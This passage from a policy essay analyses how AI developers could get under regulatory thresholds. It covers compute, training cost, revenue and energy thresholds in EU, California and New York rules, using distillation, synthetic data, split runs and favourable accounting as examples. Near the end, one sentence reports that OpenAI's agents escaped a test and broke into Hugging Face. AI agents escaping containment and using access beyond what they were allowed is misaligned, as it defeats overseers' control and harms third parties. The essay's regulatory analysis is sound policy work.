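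The Commission can still ask such a developer for information. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The limit is the larger of the two amounts, so a big company that falsifies its logs, as the hypothetical Cedar did, risks a far larger fine in Europe than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

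### Teacher models

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". A joint essay by writers from the research institute Epoch AI and the AI developer Google DeepMind gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 percent as much computation to train. This is possible because the learning that requires the most computation has already taken place in the teacher's training.

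If Elm uses its model as a teacher for a second model, the student's count can leave out most of the computation involved. Training the teacher took 1.05 × 10^26 operations. The teacher then generates 3 × 10^12 tokens of text for the student, which takes 3 × 10^24 operations. The student has 10^11 parameters and trains on 10^13 tokens, including that text, which takes another 6 × 10^24. Under the Commission's rules, the student's total includes generating the text but not training the teacher, so it is 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise the total to 1.14 × 10^26, more than twelve times as much.

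A developer that distils a model to get under the threshold is redesigning its product, and every figure it reports may be true. Distillation is well documented. Meta, for example, used a larger model called Behemoth to help train its small and medium Llama 4 models. Epoch AI presents this as ordinary practice, since smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. Distillation done for that reason is drift.

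The European Commission's annex on counting compute explicitly excludes the training of parent models used in distillation, even when the parent and the student are the same model. Lawyers may not all read the guidelines this way. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's post on Technology's Legal Edge, says that the original model's compute counts when a developer distils it, so a small version of a general-purpose model is still a general-purpose model. There is some support for this reading, because the Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle and mentions distillation in that discussion. The specific exclusion seems more persuasive than the general discussion, especially if the parent model belongs to another company.

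A developer could also keep its teacher model private. In California, a developer that trains a teacher with more than 10^26 operations is subject to the act whether or not it releases the model, although the smaller student would not need a transparency report. In the EU, most duties apply only once a model is placed on the market. The Commission counts a model that a company uses only internally as placed on the market if that use is essential to a product or service the company provides to others, but it does not say whether training a student qualifies.

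Lawmakers could count all of the teacher model's training compute toward the student's total, but that would overstate the danger of a student that learned little from the teacher. They could instead require the student's developer to name the teacher and report its training compute separately, which would alert officials without automatically triggering every duty. Officials could check the report against stored training data, which would show the teacher's outputs, and against the developer's bills for those outputs if the teacher was another company's model.

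### Synthetic data and reward models

A developer in the EU that generates private training data and leaves the compute used to do so out of its count is misreporting, because the Commission explicitly includes that compute. In California the same omission might be lawful. Epoch AI's essay estimates that synthetic data accounted for about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget of Microsoft's phi-4, though it calls that model a relatively extreme case. If generating data added 25 percent to a training run of 8.5 × 10^25, the total would be 1.06 × 10^26. A developer that read California's act narrowly would count only the 8.5 × 10^25 and stay under the threshold. The legislature could prevent this by adopting the EU's rule on synthetic data.

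That rule has its own gap, because the Commission excludes publicly accessible data. It does so because a developer that collects text from the internet may be unable to tell which parts a model wrote. But a developer could generate data itself, publish it, and leave the compute used to generate it out of its count. In the example above, publishing the teacher's text would lower the student's total from 9 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^24. This would be avoidance, though developers may be discouraged from it because competitors could also use the data. The Commission could limit the exclusion to data that the developer and its partners did not produce. It could identify who produced the data from the logs of the model that wrote it.

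The phi-4 developers obtained their data from GPT-4o, a separate, stronger model. A company that buys data this way knows how many tokens it paid for but may not know how many parameters the seller's model used for each token, so it can only guess how many operations were used to generate the data. A law could require the seller to supply that figure.

A reward model grades the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. Better grading lets the main model learn more from the same number of attempts. Epoch AI's essay reports that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Commission excludes the computation used to train a reward model from the count. It doesn't say whether developers should count the computation used to run one, although its general rule suggests they should.

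A developer could therefore shift compute from the model to the grader. This way of escaping a threshold is hypothetical, and nobody outside the companies knows how far grader compute could replace model compute. As worded, the exclusion also applies even if the reward model and the main model are the same. A developer that trained one network both to answer questions and to grade answers might therefore claim that the training in grading doesn't count. But the Commission also tells developers to count everything that directly updates the model's parameters. It could resolve the conflict by stating that the exclusion never covers updates to the released model.

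Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly updates a deployed model's parameters by default, with only specific exclusions based on clear criteria. This would at least require developers to justify each omission, but it would not settle how to treat a separate grader or teacher model, whose training updates different parameters. Epoch AI's essay notes that even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because researchers don't know how much each kind of computation adds to capability.

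### Another company's weights

Many developers start from a model that someone else has trained and published. Anyone who has the model's weights, which are the values of its parameters, can continue the training. If these developers counted only their own operations, they could build a very capable model while reporting little training compute.

In the EU, a model's training compute includes the compute used to train any weights that its developer starts from or merges into it. But the Commission does not want everyone who adjusts a model to face the full rules. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, the company has to document only the modification.

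Under these two rules, a model can exceed the threshold without any company clearly having to report it. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company continues the training for another 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the first company's model was below the threshold, and the second company added only 31 percent to the original compute, too little to make it responsible under the one-third rule.

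The gap is narrow for a single modification. It affects only original models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, and the combined total can't exceed about 1.33 × 10^25. Depending on which version the Commission treats as the original, a chain of unrelated companies could take a model further by each adding just under a third. The Commission calls the one-third figure "indicative", and its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. The Commission could close the gap by making a company responsible whenever its training takes a model past 10^25.

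If the second company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission replaces the one-third limit with a fixed one, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model poses systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise. In the example, the second company would then become responsible, because its 2.5 × 10^24 operations far exceed the smaller limit. Companies that modify models therefore have a reason to ask the original developer for the number, and a written answer would give officials a useful record.

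### Splitting a run

California's act may permit Birch's avoidance plan, in which two companies split a training run and each counts only its own 6 × 10^25 operations. The act defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, including the original run and later changes, so Birch's finished model probably qualifies. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power to train such a model. Read literally, that definition covers neither company, though a court might attribute the total to the company that finished the model.

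Common ownership of the two companies may not matter, because the act includes affiliates (companies under common control) when it measures revenue but does not mention them when it measures compute. The legislature could fix this by applying the affiliate wording to compute as well. The companies' contracts with each other and the file that one passed to the other would show that they had worked on a single model.

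The plan would be less likely to work in the EU. If the companies worked at a tenth of the scale, using 6 × 10^24 operations each, the second company would use as much compute as the original training. That is well over the one-third threshold, and the company would also have to count the compute used to train the weights it started from. If it were working on behalf of the first company, the Commission would treat all the training as the development of one model anyway. When several organisations build a model for a consortium, the consortium's coordinator is usually responsible for it.

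The Commission has taken a similar approach to high-risk systems under the AI Act, such as those used in recruitment and border control. Its draft guidelines treat linked systems as a single system to prevent circumvention, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The draft does not cover training compute, but a compute rule could apply the same principle to any group of companies that contributed to one model.

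Splitting training across cloud providers does not lower the count, because neither law counts operations by supplier. Elm could do its main run with one provider and its reinforcement learning with another. Neither provider would handle more than 9 × 10^25 operations, but the total would be 1.05 × 10^26. The arrangement is lawful, and Elm would still have to comply with the act. If Elm left out the second provider's share, it would be misstating its count, and neither provider could tell from its own records. An official with both sets of invoices could work out the total, so a useful clause would require developers to list every supplier.

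A company lowers the count even less by dividing its own work into stages. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the main training run, not the smaller experimental runs before it. If a developer called the first part of its training an experiment but kept the resulting weights, it would still have to count the compute used to produce them.

### Calling later training a new model

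Companies release frequent updates, often under new names. A developer might treat each update as a new model and start counting from zero.

The texts mostly prevent a company from restarting the count when it trains its own model further. The EU treats everything a developer does to a model after the main run as part of the same model. If a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and adds 2 × 10^24 a year later, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and it must notify the Commission. The one-third rule doesn't apply, because it covers only modifications by other companies. California also adds the compute used for later changes to that of the original run. A developer that restarted the count from zero would be misreporting under either law.

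California's wording is looser in that it seems to exclude immaterial changes. It counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". A developer might argue that each of 20 small updates was immaterial, even if together they used as much computation as one large update. The legislature could prevent this argument by counting all later training.

Developers can also gain by labeling a major update as minor. A company already covered by California's act must publish a transparency report for a new model or a "substantially modified" one. A large developer must describe in its own risk framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, so it has considerable influence over how often it must report. Requiring a new report after a fixed amount of further training would reduce that influence.

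Erben, Negele and colleagues cite OpenAI's frequent updates as an example of how hard it has become to tell a new model from a modified one. They do not suggest that OpenAI chose its names to avoid a rule. Each training run starts from a particular set of weights, so company records that identified those weights could settle many cases by showing whether a "new" model had started from scratch.

### Choosing favourable figures

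A developer that does all the work in one place and under one name can still lower the count by entering convenient numbers in the formula. With the hardware method, Elm only needs to lower its assumed utilisation from 40 percent to 37.5 percent, and few outsiders could tell which figure was right. Its main run would then appear to have taken 8.5 × 10^25 operations, and adding reinforcement learning would bring the total to just under 10^26.

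A developer could also lower its count by using inconsistent figures for peak speed. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A developer that trained with 8-bit numbers and measured utilisation against the 8-bit peak, but entered the 16-bit peak in the formula, would roughly halve its count. The Commission's instruction to count operations equally at every precision rules this out in principle.

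The model-based method can be wrong by a much larger factor. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters that was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. The correct value for D is the total of about 10 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 1.5 × 10^23 operations. A developer that entered only the 61 billion distinct tokens would report about 10^21.

A developer that knowingly uses a wrong figure is misreporting, but a count can also be lower for honest reasons. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results during training and recalculating them later. The Commission excludes these repeated calculations, so a developer may properly report fewer operations than its chips performed. A low utilisation figure could result from this exclusion, a slow network or a false entry.

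The examples of false entries here are hypothetical. Training logs record the number of tokens processed and the time each step took, and the configuration file gives the model's size. An auditor could use these to calculate the count both ways and ask about any difference. The Commission already expects developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties. It could also require both estimates, and the logs behind them, for any model near the threshold. Confirmation from the cloud provider would make those logs harder to fake.

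### Moving computation from training to use

Dogwood's redesign made up for shorter training by having the model do more work on each request, and neither law counts that extra work. The EU act describes training compute as including activities that improve a model "prior to deployment", and California counts only training and later modifications.

OpenAI's o1 shows how much such methods can improve a model. Epoch AI's essay compares it with GPT-4o, which the writers believe was its starting point, though this is unconfirmed. On graduate-level science questions, o1 in its strongest setting scored 77 percent and GPT-4o scored 48 percent. On difficult mathematics problems, the scores were 95 and 50 percent. The additional training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's main training run.

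Some of that gain came from the extra training, which counts, and some from letting the model reason for longer, which doesn't, but the comparison doesn't show how much came from each. The count is a poor indicator of either, since a developer whose main run used 9 × 10^25 operations could add a tenth and still be below 10^26. o1 is a documented case of the technique but not of gaming, because OpenAI had obvious commercial reasons to build a better model.

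Tools can also make a model more capable without additional training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a model a much better programmer by giving it access to software and databases. Another company can build such a product around a model after its release, so even an honest developer can't predict everything its model will be able to do.

Records of how much computation a model uses per request would show whether a company relied heavily on this approach, but not what a customer could achieve with more computation. Lawmakers could hardly add the computation used to answer requests to the training count, because it accumulates for as long as people use the model, and a weak but popular model would eventually exceed any limit. Testing the model with a high computing budget and good tools would address the problem more directly.

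The EU act already lets the Commission act on such tests. It can designate a model as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, regardless of how many operations its training took. A developer that gets below 10^25 operations by any of these methods can therefore still face the full set of duties, provided the Commission learns what its model can do. California's act gives officials no comparable power over a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

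## Cost, revenue and energy as measures, and how they can be manipulated

Outsiders can check figures for money and energy more easily than a count of operations, because suppliers send invoices and electricity companies read meters. Legislators in California and New York at first combined their compute thresholds with a test of training cost. Both states have since replaced the cost test with a test of the developer's revenue.

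### The original cost tests

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The cost was to be calculated from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for the result if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2026 the dollar amounts would have risen with inflation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

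New York's legislature passed a similar test in the original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The test also required more than 10^26 operations and a cost of more than $100 million, but it counted only "the final training run" and used published US cloud prices to calculate the cost. The Act's duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models.

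The act also covered some models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A smaller model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if it had "similar or equivalent capabilities" and cost more than $5 million to train. An earlier print from the New York State Senate had no minimum cost for distilled models.

The legislature repealed this text in 2026. Its replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold alone and doesn't mention distillation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a company's revenue now determines whether it counts as a large developer. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

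### From operations to dollars

To apply a cost test, a developer has to convert operations into chip-hours and chip-hours into dollars. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, it averages 3.96 × 10^14. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 70 million chip-hours.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
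|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $140 million | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| $1.80 | $126 million | 7.9 × 10^25 |
| $1.40 | $98 million | 1.02 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |

A run just above 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million at any price below about $1.42 an hour. If two developers did identical runs of this size, SB 1047 would cover the one that assumed $2 an hour but not the one that assumed $1.40.

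A model had to meet both the compute and cost thresholds, so the cost test could exempt models but never add any. At $2 per GPU-hour, the cost test made no difference, because any run above 10^26 operations cost well over $100 million. At $1, it would have raised the effective threshold to 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The inflation adjustment would have added to this drift by raising the dollar limit while computation got cheaper.

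The number format can affect a run's cost as much as the hourly price does. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million at $1.80 per chip-hour, not $126 million. Their estimate implies that each chip averages about 7.1 × 10^14 operations per second. That would be 72 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak, which is unusually high, but only 36 percent of its 8-bit peak, so the estimate is consistent with a run in 8-bit arithmetic. A developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would halve its chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, its cost would fall from $140 million to $70 million, and it would escape the cost test while performing the same number of operations.

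For fine-tuning, by contrast, almost anyone who met the compute condition of 3 × 10^25 operations would also have met the $10 million cost condition. At $2 an hour, that much compute costs about $42 million, and the hourly price would have to fall below 48 cents before it cost less than $10 million.

SB 1047 also placed duties on developers for derivatives of their models. It defined a fine-tuned derivative as one whose fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded any model fine-tuned for $10 million or less. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million buys 7 × 10^24 operations, and removing a model's safeguards might take far fewer. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this exclusion, and a court might have read the clause less literally.

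New York's $5 million limit for distilled models corresponds to about 3.6 × 10^24 operations at $2 an hour. Elm, the hypothetical developer, used 6 × 10^24 operations to train a small model distilled from its large one, which would have cost about $8.4 million at that rate. The original RAISE Act could therefore have covered the small model, but today's law does not.

Elm could still have argued that the small model was exempt because its capabilities were not similar to the large one's, or because Elm had used a technique other than supervised learning, the only kind the definition covered. It could also have tried to lower the compute price used to calculate the large model's cost. That model took 1.05 × 10^26 operations, which would cost less than $100 million at any price below about $1.36 an hour. The large model would then no longer count as a frontier model, so the small one would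 also be exempt.

### Whose prices, and which costs

Both legislatures sensibly chose market prices over the developer's own costs, because companies have wide discretion over their accounts. The invented figures below are for five developers that each use the same kind of chip for 70 million hours.

| How the developer gets and books its chips | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Rents at the market price of $2 an hour | $140 million |
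| Owns chips that cost $40,000 each with their share of equipment, and spreads this over three years | $107 million |
| Owns the same chips and spreads the cost over six years | $53 million |
| Rents from a cloud company with the same owner at $1 an hour | $70 million |
| Rents at $2 an hour and leaves out the third it paid with cloud credits | $93 million |

Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over the years a company expects to use it. Assuming a six-year life instead of three halves a chip's hourly cost, and a company can have honest reasons for choosing either. The price one affiliate charges another moves profit within a group without changing what the group spends. Cloud credits, which providers sometimes give start-ups in exchange for shares, cover computing that the start-up never pays for in cash. A market-price test puts all five developers at $140 million.

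The developer still has to decide what the market price is. Cloud companies charge different rates for an hour on demand, a year's contract and spare capacity that they can withdraw at short notice. SB 1047 called for an average without specifying which rates to include or how to weight them. New York's reference to published US prices narrowed the choice and would have let an outsider check the figure. It would probably also have produced higher figures, because large customers tend to negotiate unpublished discounts.

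Chips that a company designs for itself are harder to price, because they have no market price if the company doesn't rent them out. Suppose such a chip is half as fast as an H100, so that the run takes 140 million chip-hours. The developer could price each hour at the 65 cents that an older chip rents for, and report $91 million. Or it could price each operation at the H100's rate, and report $140 million. Both methods might count as reasonable, and a developer near the threshold would have a strong incentive to use the one that gives the lower figure.

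A government could remove most of this discretion by publishing a standard price per operation. But the cost limit would then become a compute threshold that changes with the published price. This might be useful if officials wanted the threshold to rise as computing got cheaper, though the models that were no longer covered would be no less dangerous.

Even developers too large to escape SB 1047 would have benefited from low cost estimates, because the bill tied fines to a model's compute cost. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the successor bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, puts the maximum fine at 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, lowering the price from $2 to $1.40 would have cut the maximum first fine from about $42 million to $29 million, if the fine used the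 same estimate.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

A cost figure can also be accurate and still leave out most of what a developer spent. The Chinese developer DeepSeek stated in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training its V3 model cost $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The main training run accounted for $5.328 million, extending the length of text the model could handle for $238,000, and post-training, including reinforcement learning, for only $10,000.

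DeepSeek said that its $5.576 million figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes training the R1-series model that DeepSeek distilled to help teach V3 to reason. The $2 price was notional, because DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 chips. DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier copy of V3 during the main run, so it had no abandoned work from that run to leave out.

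*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimated that V3 would need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million, but put the cost at $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure. Most of the difference comes from the paper's lower implied price of about $1.16 per chip-hour. At that price, a run of 10^26 operations on H100s would cost about $81 million. Two estimates that agree closely on the amount of computing can therefore fall on opposite sides of a $100 million limit.

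DeepSeek-V3 is an example of narrow accounting, not gaming. Its main run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, calculated at six operations per parameter per token. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek had no compute threshold to escape, although it had an obvious commercial interest in looking efficient.

Other developers' cost figures differ in what they cover. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, reports a cost of $530,000 for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model. That sum covers three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips. The developer had first trained an existing model on a further 7.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^24 operations at 46 billion active parameters. On the assumptions used above, this earlier stage would cost about $2.9 million, more than five times the reported figure, and training the original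 model would add to that.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model of the same name, gives the time each stage took. It argues that elapsed time represents the resources needed better than a single dollar figure, though it also gives a cost of $2.75 million, at $2 per chip-hour. During one stage, the developers tried four settings in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. This took about 37,000 chip-hours, worth $74,000, and a developer that counted only one of the four runs would report a quarter of that. The sum is small, but developers repeat such experiments at every stage.

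New York's original act would have let developers leave out research and failed runs because it counted only the final training run. That is defensible when the aim is to identify a dangerous model, since failed experiments don't make the released model more capable. It works less well for identifying a developer with large resources, because a company could have spent $1 billion on research and $99 million on final runs without qualifying as a large developer. The word "final" is also open to dispute when training has several stages, because a developer might claim that only the last one counts. If developers had to report the chip-hours for every stage, including the ones they think the law excludes, officials could at least see what a low figure left out.

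SB 1047 never became law, and New York replaced its cost test within months of the governor signing it, so there is no record of how developers would have responded to either.

### Revenue tests

Revenue doesn't depend on the price of a chip-hour or on what counts as a training run. In July 2025, California's legislators added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to that month's analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September, after opposition to the bill, they had raised the figure to $500 million. The test measures a company's ability to carry out the duties more than the danger of its model, since lower sales don't make a model safer.

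According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), a frontier developer with less than $500 million in annual revenue must still publish transparency reports and respect whistleblower protections. Its reports must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Unlike a larger developer, it doesn't have to summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk.

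Counting affiliates' revenue prevents the simplest form of avoidance, in which a large company puts its AI work in a subsidiary that sells nothing. New York's definition of an affiliate includes companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner, even through intermediaries. The state also treats a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person, which might stop a developer from dividing its sales among companies that follow a shared plan but have no common owner.

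A company can have influence over a developer without controlling it, and its revenue then doesn't count toward the developer's. Suppose Fir, a new laboratory, raises $5 billion from investors and spends about $280 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It has no product yet and so no revenue. A technology company with $200 billion in annual revenue owns 30 percent of Fir and supplies its chips, but doesn't control it. Neither the investment nor the technology company's revenue counts as Fir's revenue, so Fir is a frontier developer but not a large one. It doesn't have to write a risk framework or publish a risk assessment, even though it can easily afford to comply.

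A developer that gives its models away may also earn little, and anyone can modify an openly released model. New York's law also exempts universities engaged in academic research and applies only to models with some connection to the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

The tests also lag behind growth, because they use revenue from the previous calendar year. A company with revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028. For most of 2027, it could earn far more than the threshold without facing the heavier duties. Legislators could shorten this gap by testing revenue over the latest four quarters.

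A developer expecting revenue of $510 million could, for example, report less than $500 million by delaying a $15 million delivery from December to January. It would still make the sale but avoid the heavier duties for a year, as banks avoid a higher capital requirement by shrinking at year-end. A fast-growing company would gain little, since it would pass $500 million the following year anyway.

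Sales through intermediaries also give developers room to manipulate reported revenue. If customers pay $600 million for a model through a cloud marketplace and the marketplace keeps 20 percent, the developer might book either the full $600 million or its own $480 million. Under accounting rules, the choice depends partly on who controls the service before the customer receives it, which a developer can influence through its contracts. New York refers to "gross revenues" without defining the term. "Gross" favours the larger figure, but a definition would settle the matter.

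These devices work only near the threshold, and reporting false financial figures is riskier than reporting false compute counts because auditors and tax authorities examine the same accounts. Revenue is the hardest of these measures to falsify, but it is the least informative about a model. California's legislators seem to have accepted this trade-off. The July version of SB 53 required the Attorney General to report promptly if less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, but barred him from extending the law to them on his own authority.

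### From operations to electricity

None of the AI laws discussed above sets an energy threshold, but regulators can take energy into account. The Commission may consider a model's estimated energy consumption and training cost when deciding whether a model below the EU's compute threshold poses systemic risk. The AI Act gives no figure for either, so developers have no set amount to stay under. A fixed limit in gigawatt-hours would have some advantage, because the electricity company keeps a record independent of the developer's.

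A run of 10^26 operations on H100s uses about 98 gigawatt-hours (GWh), assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip over 70 million chip-hours. The chip is rated at about 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest goes to other server parts, the network, cooling and power supply losses. If a rule didn't specify where to measure energy use, a developer could report about 49 GWh by counting only the chips.

The bigger weakness is that the energy per operation changes. At the same utilisation and power draw, 8-bit arithmetic would halve the chip-hours and cut the total from 98 GWh to 49 GWh, while the operation count stayed at 10^26. The actual saving would be smaller, because some calculations need higher precision and faster chips spend more time waiting for data. DeepSeek showed that the method works at scale by training V3 largely with 8-bit arithmetic. Its aim was to save time and memory, so this was drift, but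 the same change made to get below an energy threshold would be redesign. Newer chips that do more work per unit of electricity would weaken the threshold in the same way.

The meter also measures the electricity used by the whole building. A site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) all year uses 876 GWh, of which this run would be about 11 percent. The rest might go to other experiments, to answering customers' requests or to other companies renting space. An official would have to rely on the developer to say how much of the total went to one model, and the developer could lower that figure by assigning more of the shared cooling to its other work. Checking the figure would require job records showing which chips ran the training and when, and an official who had those records could calculate the number of operations directly.

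### Power usage effectiveness

Data-centre operators often report power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overhead add 20 percent to the energy the computing equipment uses. PUE measures how efficiently a building supports its computers, so it can mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of the site's total energy use or computing output.

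Suppose a site's servers use 80 GWh and its overhead uses 16 GWh, for a total of 96 GWh and a PUE of 1.2. The operator switches to a more efficient training method that halves the servers' energy use to 40 GWh. Some of the overhead is fixed, so total overhead falls only to 12 GWh. The site now uses 52 GWh, 46 percent less than before, but its PUE has risen to 1.3.

An operator can also improve PUE without saving energy. If it replaced 4 GWh of building cooling with fans inside the servers that used the same amount, those 4 GWh would count as computing energy. The total would still be 96 GWh, but computing energy would rise to 84 GWh and PUE would fall to 1.14. Leaving idle servers switched on can lower PUE too, because they add to computing energy and may need little extra cooling. These changes would be easier to see if regulators reported total energy and computing energy separately.

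### Thresholds for data-centre sites

Some energy rules have fixed thresholds, but they apply to sites, and legislators wrote them for purposes other than AI safety. The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing power to report their energy performance. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, provides for special standards for connecting new users of 75 MW or more to the grid. At the power use assumed above, 500 kW supports a few hundred H100s and 75 MW about 54,000.

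These are limits on power, which is a rate, whereas training compute is a total. A site drawing 74 MW could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about eight weeks and stay under the Texas threshold. A site at the EU's threshold would need more than 20 years for the same run. Crossing either threshold is therefore weak evidence that anyone at the site is training a frontier model.

An operator could gain by dividing a site. A planned 140 MW campus might become two neighbouring 70 MW sites with separate companies, meters and grid connections. If both drew on the same part of the grid, the strain on it would hardly change, and the division would only avoid the rule. Building the second half 200 miles away might relieve the grid, which is part of what the Texas legislature wanted. But it would not reduce the capability of a model trained across both sites. It would probably slow the training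 somewhat, since the chips would have to exchange data over a longer distance.

How easily an operator could stay below a threshold by splitting up a data centre depends on how officials define a site. They could add together the loads of neighbouring facilities that share an owner, a substation or a main customer. The same test would be useful in Europe, where an operator could otherwise split a 900-kilowatt data centre into two of 450 kilowatts and report on neither.

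There appears to be no documented case of an operator dividing a data centre to escape the EU or Texas threshold, so this remains a prediction from the incentives. The motive would be hard to prove from a single project, because companies also build in stages to match demand and choose several sites to get enough power. Texas may eventually provide better evidence, since many companies are asking to connect large loads there. If the rule is making them split projects, requests for 70 to 75 MW should have become more common after 2025, with no similar rise in states that have no threshold at that level.

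## Does gaming undermine targeted AI controls? The argument step by step

A threshold can be easy to game and still work, if developers have no reason to game it or if the models that slip under it aren't dangerous. The claim that gaming undermines targeted AI controls depends on four premises:

1. Crossing the threshold costs a developer enough that it would rather avoid doing so.
2. The developer can stay below the threshold and lose little capability.
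3. The regulator will not notice, or cannot respond.
4. The models that escape are the ones the rule was meant to cover.

The argument needs all four premises. But if crossing the threshold put no burden on developers and the other three premises were true, the control could still fail through drift, because a developer that trains efficiently to save money can end up below the threshold without trying to. Evidence that small training runs produce dangerous models therefore counts against thresholds but doesn't show that anyone has gamed them.

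### Whether crossing the line costs enough to avoid

Most developers have little to avoid under California's act, since most of its duties apply only above both the compute and the revenue thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Enforcement is also light. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A company that disliked the duties could more easily comply poorly than redesign its training to escape them.

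The largest developers have not behaved as if they wanted to escape the act. OpenAI opposed it before it passed but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The month before, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic wants a federal threshold one-tenth of California's. Public support is easy to give, and OpenAI had a reputation to repair. A company could praise the rule in public while privately limiting the compute in its training runs to stay below the threshold. But a company that has already trained a model above 10^26 operations would gain little from doing so, because the act still treats it as a frontier developer.

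This premise may soon become true. On November 16, 2026, California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The agency recommends mandatory standards, continuing assessment by licensed outside evaluators, and state power to order an immediate shutdown. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin describes further proposals. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, and the state could cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. If a company could not prove compliance, a court could stop it from developing models further.

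These are recommendations to a legislature that returns on December 7. If lawmakers attach them to the existing definitions, staying under 10^26 will be worth much more than it is now. In the simple model of a developer's choice used earlier, a company that wanted a run of 10^27 operations would cut it to 10^26 only if that avoided at least $980 million in costs. A company with sales of $50 billion a year takes in about $4.2 billion a month, so losing a quarter of one month's sales in a dispute with the regulator would cost it more than $980 million.

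The cap would also create a new proxy to game. Wiblin warns that the law must define AI research in a way that companies "can't relabel their way around". For example, a developer could describe an agent's improvements to training code as ordinary software engineering.

### What a developer gives up by staying below

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argued in spring 2024 that developers would cut their compute with or without a law. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, he compared compute thresholds with US rules that become stricter as a bank gets bigger. Banks generally want to grow despite the rules, whereas every developer would already like to spend less on compute, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. Ball cited a model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about an eighteenth of the parameters. The reduction in training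 compute may have been smaller, since developers often train small models on more data.

In 2024, Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, questioned whether compute tracks risk and warned that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the thresholds' role as a first filter, and that better algorithms might weaken the link between compute and risk only gradually.

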